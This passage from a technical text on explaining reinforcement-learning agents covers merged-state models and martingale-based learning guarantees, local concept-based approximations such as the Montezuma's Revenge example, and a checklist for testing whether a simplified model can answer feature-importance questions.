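They show that the agent's observations may not be independent, even if the environment is a Markov decision process. In their example, a merged state A contains two hidden states, each of which leads to either B or C. The first leads to B 60% of the time, and the second leads to B 40% of the time. B always returns to the first hidden state and C to the second.

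If the agent starts in the first hidden state, it goes to B on both of its first two visits to A with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. The overall chance of going to B on the second visit is 0.52, so if the visits were independent, the probability would be $0.6 \times 0.52 = 0.312$. Most guarantees for learned models assume independence, so they don't apply here.

Starre and colleagues obtain a guarantee with a result for martingales, which allows this kind of dependence but requires more data. With three possible next states, it takes about 4,060 observations of a state and action to be 95% confident that the errors in the next states' estimated probabilities add up to at most 0.1, compared with about 960 if the observations were independent. Starre and colleagues use this guarantee to prove that an agent can learn to act nearly optimally if the merged states are similar enough, with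 a penalty that grows with the differences between them.

The guarantee is that the learned model approaches an average over the hidden states the agent visited. In the example, a long run of data gives a 50% chance of going from A to B, which is wrong for both hidden states. The previous observation helps predict this transition, since the chance is 60% after B and 40% after C, but the merged model ignores it, so any importance value for the previous observation would be zero.

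More data will not correct the model's averaging over hidden states, and a different policy could change the average by visiting those states in different proportions. The dependence between transitions in the same episode is a reason to resample whole episodes when refitting a model, because resampling individual transitions could make the importance values look more stable than they are.

### Models that only need to be right nearby

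A simplified model does not have to cover the whole environment. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe local approximations for explaining plans. The model uses concepts that a person has supplied and only has to match a simulator on a chosen set of states. If $C(s)$ lists the concepts that are true in state $s$, and $T(s,a)$ is the simulator's next state, then for every chosen state and action the local model must satisfy

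$$\hat T(C(s),a) = C(T(s,a))$$

It must also give each action the same cost as the simulator does.

One example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a character has to jump over a skull to reach a key. The game's images and memory contents would mean little to most players, so the local model uses concepts such as standing next to the skull or holding the key. For each concept, a classifier learns from examples which game states the concept applies to. The states chosen for the local model can be those within a few steps of the plan.

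Local models suit environments in which links come and go. While the finger isn't touching the object, a model with no link between them is exactly right. But if changing a feature moves the finger into contact, the local model can no longer calculate the effect.

For the same reason, the chosen states should include those the agent's alternative actions would lead to. Sreedharan and colleagues include states near the foil, the alternative plan the person asking had in mind. Their definition requires an exact match and assumes deterministic outcomes, so applying it to a learned world model would require a tolerance for error and, if outcomes are random, a comparison of probabilities. The person's list of concepts may also be incomplete, in which case the local model has the same problem as any model with a dropped feature.

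### A checklist for simplified models

These checks apply to one importance question at a time.

1. **Does the model include every feature the question is about?** If not, reject it for that question. Report the importance of a dropped feature as unknown, not as zero.
2. **Does the policy respond to a dropped feature?** Alter the feature in real states and run the policy. If the action changes, the agent uses it.
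3. **Is a dropped feature correlated with one that remains?** The model can still be used for prediction on similar data. For the effect of changing the remaining feature, accept it only if there is good reason to think that the correlation comes entirely from that feature's effect on the dropped one.
4. **Do the states in a merged group behave alike?** Take several real states from the same group and compare the policy's actions and the effects of changing a feature. Split the group if they differ by enough to change the conclusion.
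5. **Could a removed link matter in some states?** Run the intervention-response test separately for situations such as contact and free movement, over as many steps as the importance value covers.
6. **Does the question involve rare outcomes?** If so, reject a model that keeps only the most likely outcome.
7. **Does a fuller model give the same answer?** Fit the most detailed model the data can support and compare the signs and rankings that the conclusion relies on. If they differ, use real trials or further tests to find out which model is wrong.
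8. **Does the calculation stay where the model is valid?** Check both the original and the altered rollouts. If either leaves the tested states, shorten the rollout or reject the model for that question.
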